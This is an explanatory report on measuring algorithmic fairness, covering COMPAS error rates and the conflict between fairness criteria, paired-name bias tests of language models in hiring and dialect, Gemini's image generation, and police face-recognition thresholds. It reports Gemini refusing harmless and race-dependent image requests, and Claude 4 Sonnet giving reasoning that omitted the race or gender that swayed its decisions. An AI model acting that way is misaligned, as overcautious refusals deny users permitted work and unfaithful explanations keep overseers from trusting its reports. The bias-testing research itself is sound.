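Defendants answer a questionnaire about past arrests, work, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family, but not about race. The software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

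The news organisation ProPublica tested the tool in 2016. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. They treated a medium or high score as a flag. These are the results for the Black and white defendants in the two-year sample:

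| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten flagged people in each reoffended. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that individual scores also meant much the same for both groups. For example, 61% of Black defendants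 and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

ProPublica found a gap in false positive rates of 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 25, which chance cannot explain. The gap in predictive value is only 4 points, with an interval of about 0 to 8.

Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had dropped recently scored people who had not reoffended but kept those who had. This error inflates the base rates and predictive values. It has much less effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

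Critics also objected that counting medium scores as flags set the threshold too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found a large gap in error rates at a higher threshold too. Differences in criminal history did not account for all of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

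### Four criteria

ProPublica and Northpointe used different fairness criteria. The table gives the four most common criteria, with the COMPAS figures for Black defendants first and white defendants second. TP and FP are the numbers of people the tool flagged correctly and incorrectly, TN and FN are the numbers it correctly and incorrectly did not flag, and N is the total number of people in the group. S is a person's score, and Y is 1 if the person reoffends.

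| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | In symbols | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of people flagged | (TP + FP) / N | 59%, 35% |
| Equal error rates | The false positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45%, 23% |
| | and the false negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 28%, 48% |
| Equal predictive value | The share of flagged people who reoffend | TP / (TP + FP) | 63%, 59% |
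| Calibration | The share who reoffend at each score | P(Y = 1 given S = s), for every s | 61%, 60% at a score of 7 |

Equal selection rates are the only criterion that does not depend on what people go on to do. They are therefore poorly suited to predicting crime, but they are common in hiring, where US guidance treats it as a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

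A score can be calibrated for two groups and still have a different predictive value for each. Suppose a calibrated tool flags everyone with a risk above 50%, and all the flagged people have a risk of either 60% or 90%. If half of the flagged people in one group have a 90% risk, but only a tenth of those in another group do, the predictive values are 75% and 63%.

### Why the criteria conflict

In an invented example, a tool classifies people in two groups of 1,000, with base rates of 50% and 30%. It has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups.

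In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. If 60% of flags are right, the tool makes 500 flags, of which 200 are wrong. Another 500 people in this group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them. If 60% of flags are again right, it makes 300 flags, of which 120 are wrong. But 700 people in this group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 17%.

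Chouldechova states the general rule as an equation relating the base rate (p), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which can be derived in three steps.

1. Of the pN people who reoffend, the tool flags TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. Wrong and right flags are in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend, which gives:

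FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for the second. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly, in which case PPV is 1 and both rates are zero.

A developer can choose which quantity to let vary, but each choice has a drawback. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% with the same predictive value, the tool would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Chouldechova estimates that COMPAS would similarly have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to match the false positive rate for white defendants. Alternatively, the first tool could have false positive and false negative rates of 40% in both groups, but then only 39% of flagged people in the second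 group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores meant as probabilities. Their first condition is that the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

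To see why, let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of people who do not. In a calibrated group, the average of all scores equals the base rate p, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case a is 1 and b is 0, and the first equation holds for any p. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

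These results hold for any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition, so abandoning the software would not avoid the conflict. Greater accuracy reduces the conflict. In the invented example, a predictive value of 90% and a false negative rate of 10% would give false positive rates of 10% and 4%. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, also argues that improving overall accuracy reduces the unfairness.

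### The case for equal error rates

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Those who prefer equal error rates focus on the people the tool misclassifies. They argue that a Black defendant who would not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of jail than a white defendant who also would not reoffend.

Chouldechova shows how a difference in error rates can produce a difference in punishment. If a flag adds a fixed amount to the penalty, then among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty differs between groups by that amount times the difference in false positive rates. If a COMPAS flag added ten months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants who did not. Among defendants who did reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.0 months more. These differences are calculated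 from an assumed penalty, and ProPublica's figures do not show how much the scores changed judges' decisions.

Other arguments depend on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that using a model that performs worse for a disadvantaged group can reinforce earlier injustice. They consider this unfair if the developer could improve the model for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others. Grant points out that poor people who would stay out of trouble struggle to prove it, because they share so many recorded traits with people who would not.

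### The case for one threshold

The main alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider a court that detains anyone with at least a 25% risk of committing a violent crime. With the Broward data, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper mistakenly swaps the two figures; its argument depends on white defendants facing the stricter threshold.) The court would then release a Black defendant with a 30% risk and detain a white defendant with a 20% risk.

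Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how equalising false positive rates or detention rates across racial groups would affect violent crime. They trained their own risk model on 3,377 Broward County defendants, without using race, and compared rules that would each detain 30% of them. Equalising false positive rates led to an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants than applying a single risk threshold to everyone, and 14% of the people detained were below that threshold. Equalising detention rates led to an estimated 9% more violent crime than the single threshold.

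The single threshold still affected the two groups unequally, detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a more lenient threshold for Black defendants could also harm Black communities, because victims often live in the same community as the offender. But they accept that different thresholds could be right if detention does more harm to some people, such as single parents, than to others.

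Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that a false positive rate is a poor measure of how a court treats people near the threshold. Suppose a court wrongly detains 200 of the 500 people in a group who would not reoffend, a rate of 40%. If police then arrest 300 more people from that group for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all and none reoffends, the rate falls to 25%, even though nobody is better off and 300 more people have been arrested. Making the predictions worse can also lower the rate. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise false positive rates by blurring Black defendants' scores until the scores were barely better than random.

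In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden imagines that each person gets a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. Each room should get 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Hedden argues that nobody has been treated unfairly, so equal error rates are not necessary for fairness, though calibration may be.

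Critics of this argument, in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accept that error-rate criteria are not necessary for every system but argue that they might be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. The example also leaves out the reason COMPAS is controversial, which is that discrimination can affect a defendant's arrest record, job and address. In the example, people get their coins by chance.

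Calibration is too weak to be the only test. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a score above 30%. The designer separates Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the same information about white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated, but the court detains only Black defendants. A lender could also discriminate with calibrated scores by basing them on postcode alone. The argument for one threshold therefore works only if the scores use the available information equally well for every group.

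Northpointe's defence has a similar gap, because the same COMPAS score corresponded to different risks of reoffending for men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it, and in this case leaving sex out of the model made it less fair to women.

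### When arrests distort the base rate

Both sides measure reoffending by re-arrest. Police never solve most property crimes, and Chouldechova warns that tests of fairness may be misleading if police catch offenders from one group more often than from another.

Suppose, in the invented example, that half of each group really reoffends, but police re-arrest every reoffender in the first group and only three in five in the second. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%, as before. The tool still flags 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and 60% of the flags in each still appear to be right. Suppose also that all 300 flagged people in the second group actually reoffended, and police missed 120 of them. The tool then passes the test of equal predictive value on the arrest records, but its true false positive rates are 40% in the first group, where it wrongly flagged 200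 people, and zero in the second.

This applies to COMPAS more for some crimes than for others. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that police are much more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people than white people for the same drug offences. Arrests seem to be a more reliable measure of violent crime, because the racial mix of the people arrested is close to what victims report. In the Broward data, police re-arrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, and uneven policing probably does not explain all of that gap. But the score that ProPublica mainly studied predicts any new offence, including minor ones, so its base rates are less reliable. If police also use such predictions to decide where to patrol, a feedback loop can make the records worse.

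*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) instead questions the decision itself. It argues that fairness criteria conflict because one decision is judged in isolation, and favours reforms that reduce the underlying inequality or the harm a decision does.

### Choosing a criterion for a particular use

Official guidance is of limited help. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that AI-governance frameworks rarely explain how to choose between competing versions of fairness. The consequences of a flag narrow the choice considerably:

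- If a flag leads to a penalty, such as jail or a fraud investigation, the false positive rate matters most, because it covers the people who suffer without cause.
- If a flag leads to help, such as extra medical care, the false negative rate matters most, because it covers the people who needed help and did not get it.
- If someone reads the score as a probability, it should be calibrated for every group large enough to test. Otherwise the reader will be misled about some of them.

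An organisation should choose its main criterion, and the largest gap between groups it will accept, before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure looks best. It should still publish all the counts, as ProPublica did, so that others can calculate the other measures.

If the gap is too large, a better label and more informative inputs are the first remedies to try, since they can help one group without harming another. Raising the threshold for everyone also reduces wrongful flags in both groups, though the ratio between their rates may grow. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate for Black defendants went from twice the rate for white defendants to three times. Separate thresholds by race are a last resort in the United States, where courts look closely at any government decision that explicitly uses race, although Hellman argues the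 law is less of an obstacle than many assume.

### Small groups and combined groups

An error rate is often calculated from far fewer people than the group contains. If half of a group of 100 people reoffend, the false positive rate is based on only the 50 who do not. Comparing two groups adds uncertainty. If a tool wrongly flags 9 of 20 people in one group and 5 of 20 in another, the measured gap is 20 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from 49 points in the same direction to 9 points in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 25% and 35%, a tester needs about 330 people who do not reoffend in each group.

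ProPublica's data included too few Native American defendants to support any conclusion about them. After adjustment, their odds of a medium or high score were about four times those of white defendants, but the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 18 times. Summarizing this as "no significant difference" would be misleading. The tester should report the interval and either pool several years of data or collect more. Merging small groups into "other" gives a more precise estimate, but that estimate may not be accurate for any of the groups.

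A group can also be left out of the wider debate even when it is large enough to study. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examined pretrial scores for Hispanic defendants, who had received little attention in the argument about COMPAS, and reported evidence of disparate impact on them.

Reporting error rates separately for each characteristic can mislead, as the Face++ results in Gender Shades showed, and can even hide a gap completely. Suppose a tool's false positive rate is 30% for Black women and white men, and 10% for Black men and white women, with equal numbers in each group. The rate is then 20% for Black people, white people, women and men.

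Testing every combination can produce false alarms. Six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands make 36 groups. If the tool treated them all alike, and the tester checked each one independently with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. Testers would do better to choose a few combinations in advance, such as Black women, based on past failures or complaints. Any other gap that turns up is a reason to repeat the test on new data.

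### Missing group data

Measuring errors by group requires knowing who belongs to which group. ProPublica used the race recorded by the sheriff's office, which may not match how defendants describe themselves. The best method is usually to ask people, explain why, and store the answers where the staff who make decisions cannot see them. An organisation can exclude race from the model's inputs and still use it to compare error rates.

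Some organisations instead guess people's group from names, addresses or photographs, and wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the method randomly puts 20% of each in the other group, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12. If the wrong guesses are not random, the measured gap could be too large or too small. A tester can estimate the error by asking a random sample of people for their group and comparing their answers with the guesses.

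People who decline to state their group may differ from those who do. The tester should report the system's error rate for them separately and calculate how much the gap between groups would change if most of them belonged to one group. If that change could reverse the conclusion about whether the system is fair, the test is inconclusive.

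## Testing general-purpose language and image models for bias

Testers could calculate error rates for COMPAS because it makes one kind of prediction, about a known group of people, and court records later show whether it was right. Large language models, which underlie chatbots, have no fixed task or group of users. An employer might ask one to shortlist applicants, suggest a salary or draft a rejection letter, and most of these requests have no recorded right answer.

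A tester of a general-purpose model has to choose a task, and the choice can change the result. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated salaries averaging $899 more for the male versions. The top five jobs it suggested for the two versions overlapped only partly, but across the five models the lists for male versions tilted only slightly towards management jobs. A tester who checked only whether the models suggested more senior jobs for men would have missed most of the differences.

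Small changes in the wording of a prompt, the instructions a model receives, can also change the result. Results can vary by chance too, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A finding that "ChatGPT is biased" or "ChatGPT is fair" means little unless the study reports the version, prompt and settings.

### The paired test

Even without a right answer, a tester can check whether a model's answer changes when only the person's identity changes. Economists developed this method by sending employers fictitious job applications. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, which Keita and colleagues cite, distinctively Black names reduced the rate at which employers made contact by 2.1 percentage points. A version for language models has six steps:

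1. Choose a task and write the prompt. If a product is already in use, copy its prompt exactly.
2. Take a text, such as a résumé, and remove anything that suggests the person's group.
3. Make two copies that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated identity. Use many names, since a single name can also suggest a person's income or education.
4. Check that the model picks up the intended identity. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to guess, the models recognised the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.
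5. Submit each copy separately, several times if the answers vary, and include a copy with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name at all. A comparison between the named versions could have missed this.
6. Count the pairs in which the two copies got different decisions, and compare how often each group won.

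Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models for racial bias in hiring. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They used 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings. The two candidates in each pair differed only in name, with one name distinctively white and the other distinctively Black.

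In 24,024 pairs of one white-named and one Black-named candidate, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It made the same decision on both candidates in the other 22,628. Its acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named candidates, or (953 − 443) / 24,024.

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of split decisions. The standard error is √(953 + 443 − 510²/24,024) / 24,024, or 0.155 percentage points, where 510 is the difference between the two counts. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 1.82 to 2.43 points, which is 1.96 standard errors on either side. Gao and colleagues got the same interval by repeatedly resampling the job postings.

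A test with 300 pairs would have been too small to show reliably which names the model favoured. At the same rates, about 12 split decisions would favour the white name and 6 the Black name. The measured gap would be 2 percentage points, but the true gap could be from about 5 points in favour of white names to 1 point in favour of Black names. Yet a gap of this size matters in large-scale use. If an employer screened 100,000 Black applicants with this model and prompt, about 2,100 fewer would get a phone interview than if they had white names.

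### How models judge dialect

Writing can reveal a person's background even without a name. African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, in which "they be feelin too real" describes something that happens habitually. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether language models judge its speakers differently. (Nature published the study that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.)

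The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. They put both versions into prompts such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and compared how likely each model was to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got broadly consistent results. They tested 12 versions of five models, the most recent being GPT-4.

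GPT-4 gave very different answers depending on whether the prompt mentioned race. When it did, the five adjectives the model associated most strongly with African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt instead contained text in African American English and didn't mention race, the adjectives it associated most strongly with the writer were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

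One possible reason is training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind rated highly. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3, which did not, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly better. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognise open racism and remove it, but are less aware of prejudice based on dialect. A company that tests a model only by asking directly about racial groups will miss this prejudice.

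The models also made different hypothetical decisions about the two sets of speakers. They associated the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with professor, psychologist and economist. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. A tweet is not a reasonable basis for a conviction, so only the differences between the rates are informative. They show that dialect affected the models' answers, but they don't show how a model would respond to the evidence in a real case.

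More recent models have the same problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Given one tweet at a time, the models generally rated those in the dialect as less articulate and more incoherent, although most of the differences were small or moderate. The differences grew when the models were given both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was 52% larger. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than a test of one applicant at a time would suggest.

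The problem also occurs in German. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, with 350 texts in seven German dialects and standard German versions of the same texts. They asked the models, for example, which of two writers should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. All ten models showed bias against dialect speakers. In a word-association test, the models linked dialect speakers with unfriendliness, although people in Germany tend to see them as friendly.

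Bui and colleagues found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it only included a sample of it. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons. Hofmann and colleagues had found less bias when they named the group, but they named a race rather than a dialect. Both later papers present their results as contradicting that finding, but all three results could be true if developers have trained models to avoid insulting racial groups and paid little attention to dialects.

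Kondapally and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the average gap between the scores for about half of the traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but increased it for others.

It is also unclear how a chatbot should reply to someone who writes in a dialect. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), recent models can recognise the patterns of African American English but overwhelmingly reply in mainstream English. Telling them to reply in the dialect may increase stereotyping, because earlier research found that models were especially prone to it when imitating a dialect.

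### Names on résumés

The most widely cited résumé test, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), examined three embedding models rather than a chatbot. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. An employer could use one to find the résumés closest to a job description.

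Wilson and Caliskan put different names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each description. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of their tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men were favored over Black men in every comparison. The 85.1% figure does not measure how large the preference for white names was.

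The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. To reflect the make-up of the US population, they had picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, Black names had an advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was. That would still harm Black applicants if their names are rarer in the training text, but testers using different lists of names could reach opposite conclusions.

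### Newer models often favour Black and female applicants

In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white candidates. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black candidates. The table gives the results for six of the 14 models, in percentage points.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
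| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The gaps of 0.18 and 0.37 points could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The largest race gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, was for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A larger Llama model showed no clear race gap.

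Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how developers trained the models. They argue that bias in either direction is unacceptable. The definition of a bias failure supports this, because an employer has no good reason to treat two identical résumés differently.

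Other studies also find a preference for women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the models tested were on average 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese résumés and found that four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave significantly higher scores to female names, though the average effect was small.

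The salary estimates favoured men instead. In the study by Keita and colleagues, all five models estimated higher pay for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Some of this gap came from other differences in wording, because the male résumés contained words such as "technical" where the female ones had words such as "understanding". When the researchers made the wording identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models they retested if the prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one if it cast the model as a senior expert. Most of these models were older than the newest ones in the other tests. Still, an employer should test both interview selection and salary estimates, because a model could favour women for interviews and then suggest paying them less.

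### Adding realistic detail

A model can pass a simple test and still fail in realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used short prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

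Asking these three models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used an older Claude model for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's description included phrases about diversity, but removing them made little difference.

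Reading a model's explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names would not eliminate the bias, because some models also favoured candidates in the alumni network of a historically Black college.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. They compared activations for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women, to find one direction in those numbers for race and another for gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation to the midpoint along both directions. The remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points, though one model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's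 internal workings, which a company renting a chatbot over the internet does not have.

### What happened to real users

None of these résumé and dialect studies followed real applicants or defendants. They show that a model can treat people unequally, but not that anyone lost a job or went to prison because of it. Even Karvonen and Marks's more realistic prompts typically left out a detailed job description. Documenting such harm would require an employer's records or evidence from a lawsuit, such as the discrimination case against the hiring-software company Workday, which a judge allowed to proceed in June 2026.

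The evidence of a failure in use is better for image generators. Early ones tended to depict people as white and male. Critics accused OpenAI's DALL-E 2 of reproducing racial stereotypes as soon as it came out, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. Google tried to avoid this when it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, but overcorrected.

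Google's Gemini generated Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings when users asked for historical scenes, and it apparently refused some requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). According to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*, Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director at Google, at first defended the range of people in the images, saying it reflected the company's "global user base", but accepted that historical requests needed more care. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

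Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked, such as whether Gemini added words to users' requests.

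The apparent refusals are the clearer bias failure, because they would mean Gemini treated similar requests differently depending on race. The historical images also misrepresented the past. Real users encountered both problems, but there seems to be no public count of how many. The harm was offence and poor service rather than a lost job.

A good test needs two sets of requests, because these images would have scored well on a test that only rewarded variety. For an open request, such as "a doctor", the tester should generate many images and count who appears in them. The developer first has to decide what mix to aim for, since the doctors in one country differ from those in the world overall. For a specific request, such as "a white veterinarian" or "a German soldier in 1943", the tester should count how many images match it and how often the model refuses. The tester should also compare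 refusal rates between requests that differ only in the stated race.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), and promised better testing and a stricter launch process. That August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that pictures of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3, initially for paying users writing in English. It mentioned technical improvements, better test sets and attempts by testers to provoke failures, but gave no test results. Users therefore could not tell from the announcement how far Google had fixed either problem.

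## Setting match thresholds and checking matches in police face recognition

The products tested in Gender Shades classified faces as male or female. Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task with different errors. Two safeguards are supposed to keep a wrong match from leading to an arrest. A threshold removes weak matches, and a trained person checks the rest.

### How a database search works

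Suppose a shop's camera records a theft and nobody recognises the thief. A search has four steps:

1. An officer submits a still from the video, called the probe image. The software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the photographs in a database, often of people whom police have arrested.
2. The software gives each photograph a similarity score. As POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains, the technology estimates how similar two faces are. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that they belong to the same person, and the same score can mean different things in different products.
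3. The software discards photographs that score below the threshold and returns the rest as a ranked candidate list.
4. An operator compares the candidates with the still by eye. If one looks right, the operator passes the name to an investigator, who should then look for other evidence.

Without a threshold, the software returns candidates even if the thief is not in the database, because some photograph always has the highest score.

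The software can make two kinds of error. It can leave the right photograph off the candidate list when the person sought is on file, or it can list other people when that person is not on file. Testers measure the second error with the false positive rate, which is the share of searches for people not on file that return at least one candidate.

The chance that a search returns a wrong candidate depends on the size of the database as well as on the threshold. If each comparison between two different people has a one in ten million chance of scoring above the threshold, a search of 25,000 photographs has a 0.25% chance of returning a wrong candidate, and a search of 19 million has an 85% chance. This calculation treats each comparison as independent. Real errors cluster on certain faces, so the risk usually rises less steeply, but a threshold that works well on a small database can still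 be much too low for a national one.

### Two tests of Amazon Rekognition

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested Rekognition, a service that Amazon was selling to police. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every sitting member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. According to the ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, the test cost $12.33.

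The ACLU's test falsely matched 28 members of Congress, about 5% of the total. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of members. This implies that roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 white members. With only 28 errors, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points. The ACLU also did not report the racial mix of the arrest photographs, which can affect each group's false match rate.

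The ACLU of Massachusetts ran a similar test in 2019, comparing the official portraits of 188 professional athletes with 20,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition falsely matched 27 of the athletes (14%), including Duron Harmon of the New England Patriots. The group did not report results by race, so its test is evidence of false matches but not of a racial disparity.

Both were tests, not police searches. No officer reviewed the results, and nobody was investigated because of them.

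Amazon objected that the 2018 test used the default threshold of 80%. It considered 80% adequate for recognising everyday objects but recommended 99% for police work. It said it had repeated the test at 99%, with a much larger collection of faces, and found no false matches.

The objection is reasonable, since a higher threshold removes false matches. But Amazon did not publish the data behind its own test or report how many true matches the software would miss at 99%. Amazon had also chosen the default, and police customers did not have to change it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold.

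### The UK's Police National Database

A British government test provides better evidence. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, every force in England and Wales searches custody photographs in the Police National Database after a crime. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports about 25,000 searches a month and about 19 million photographs.

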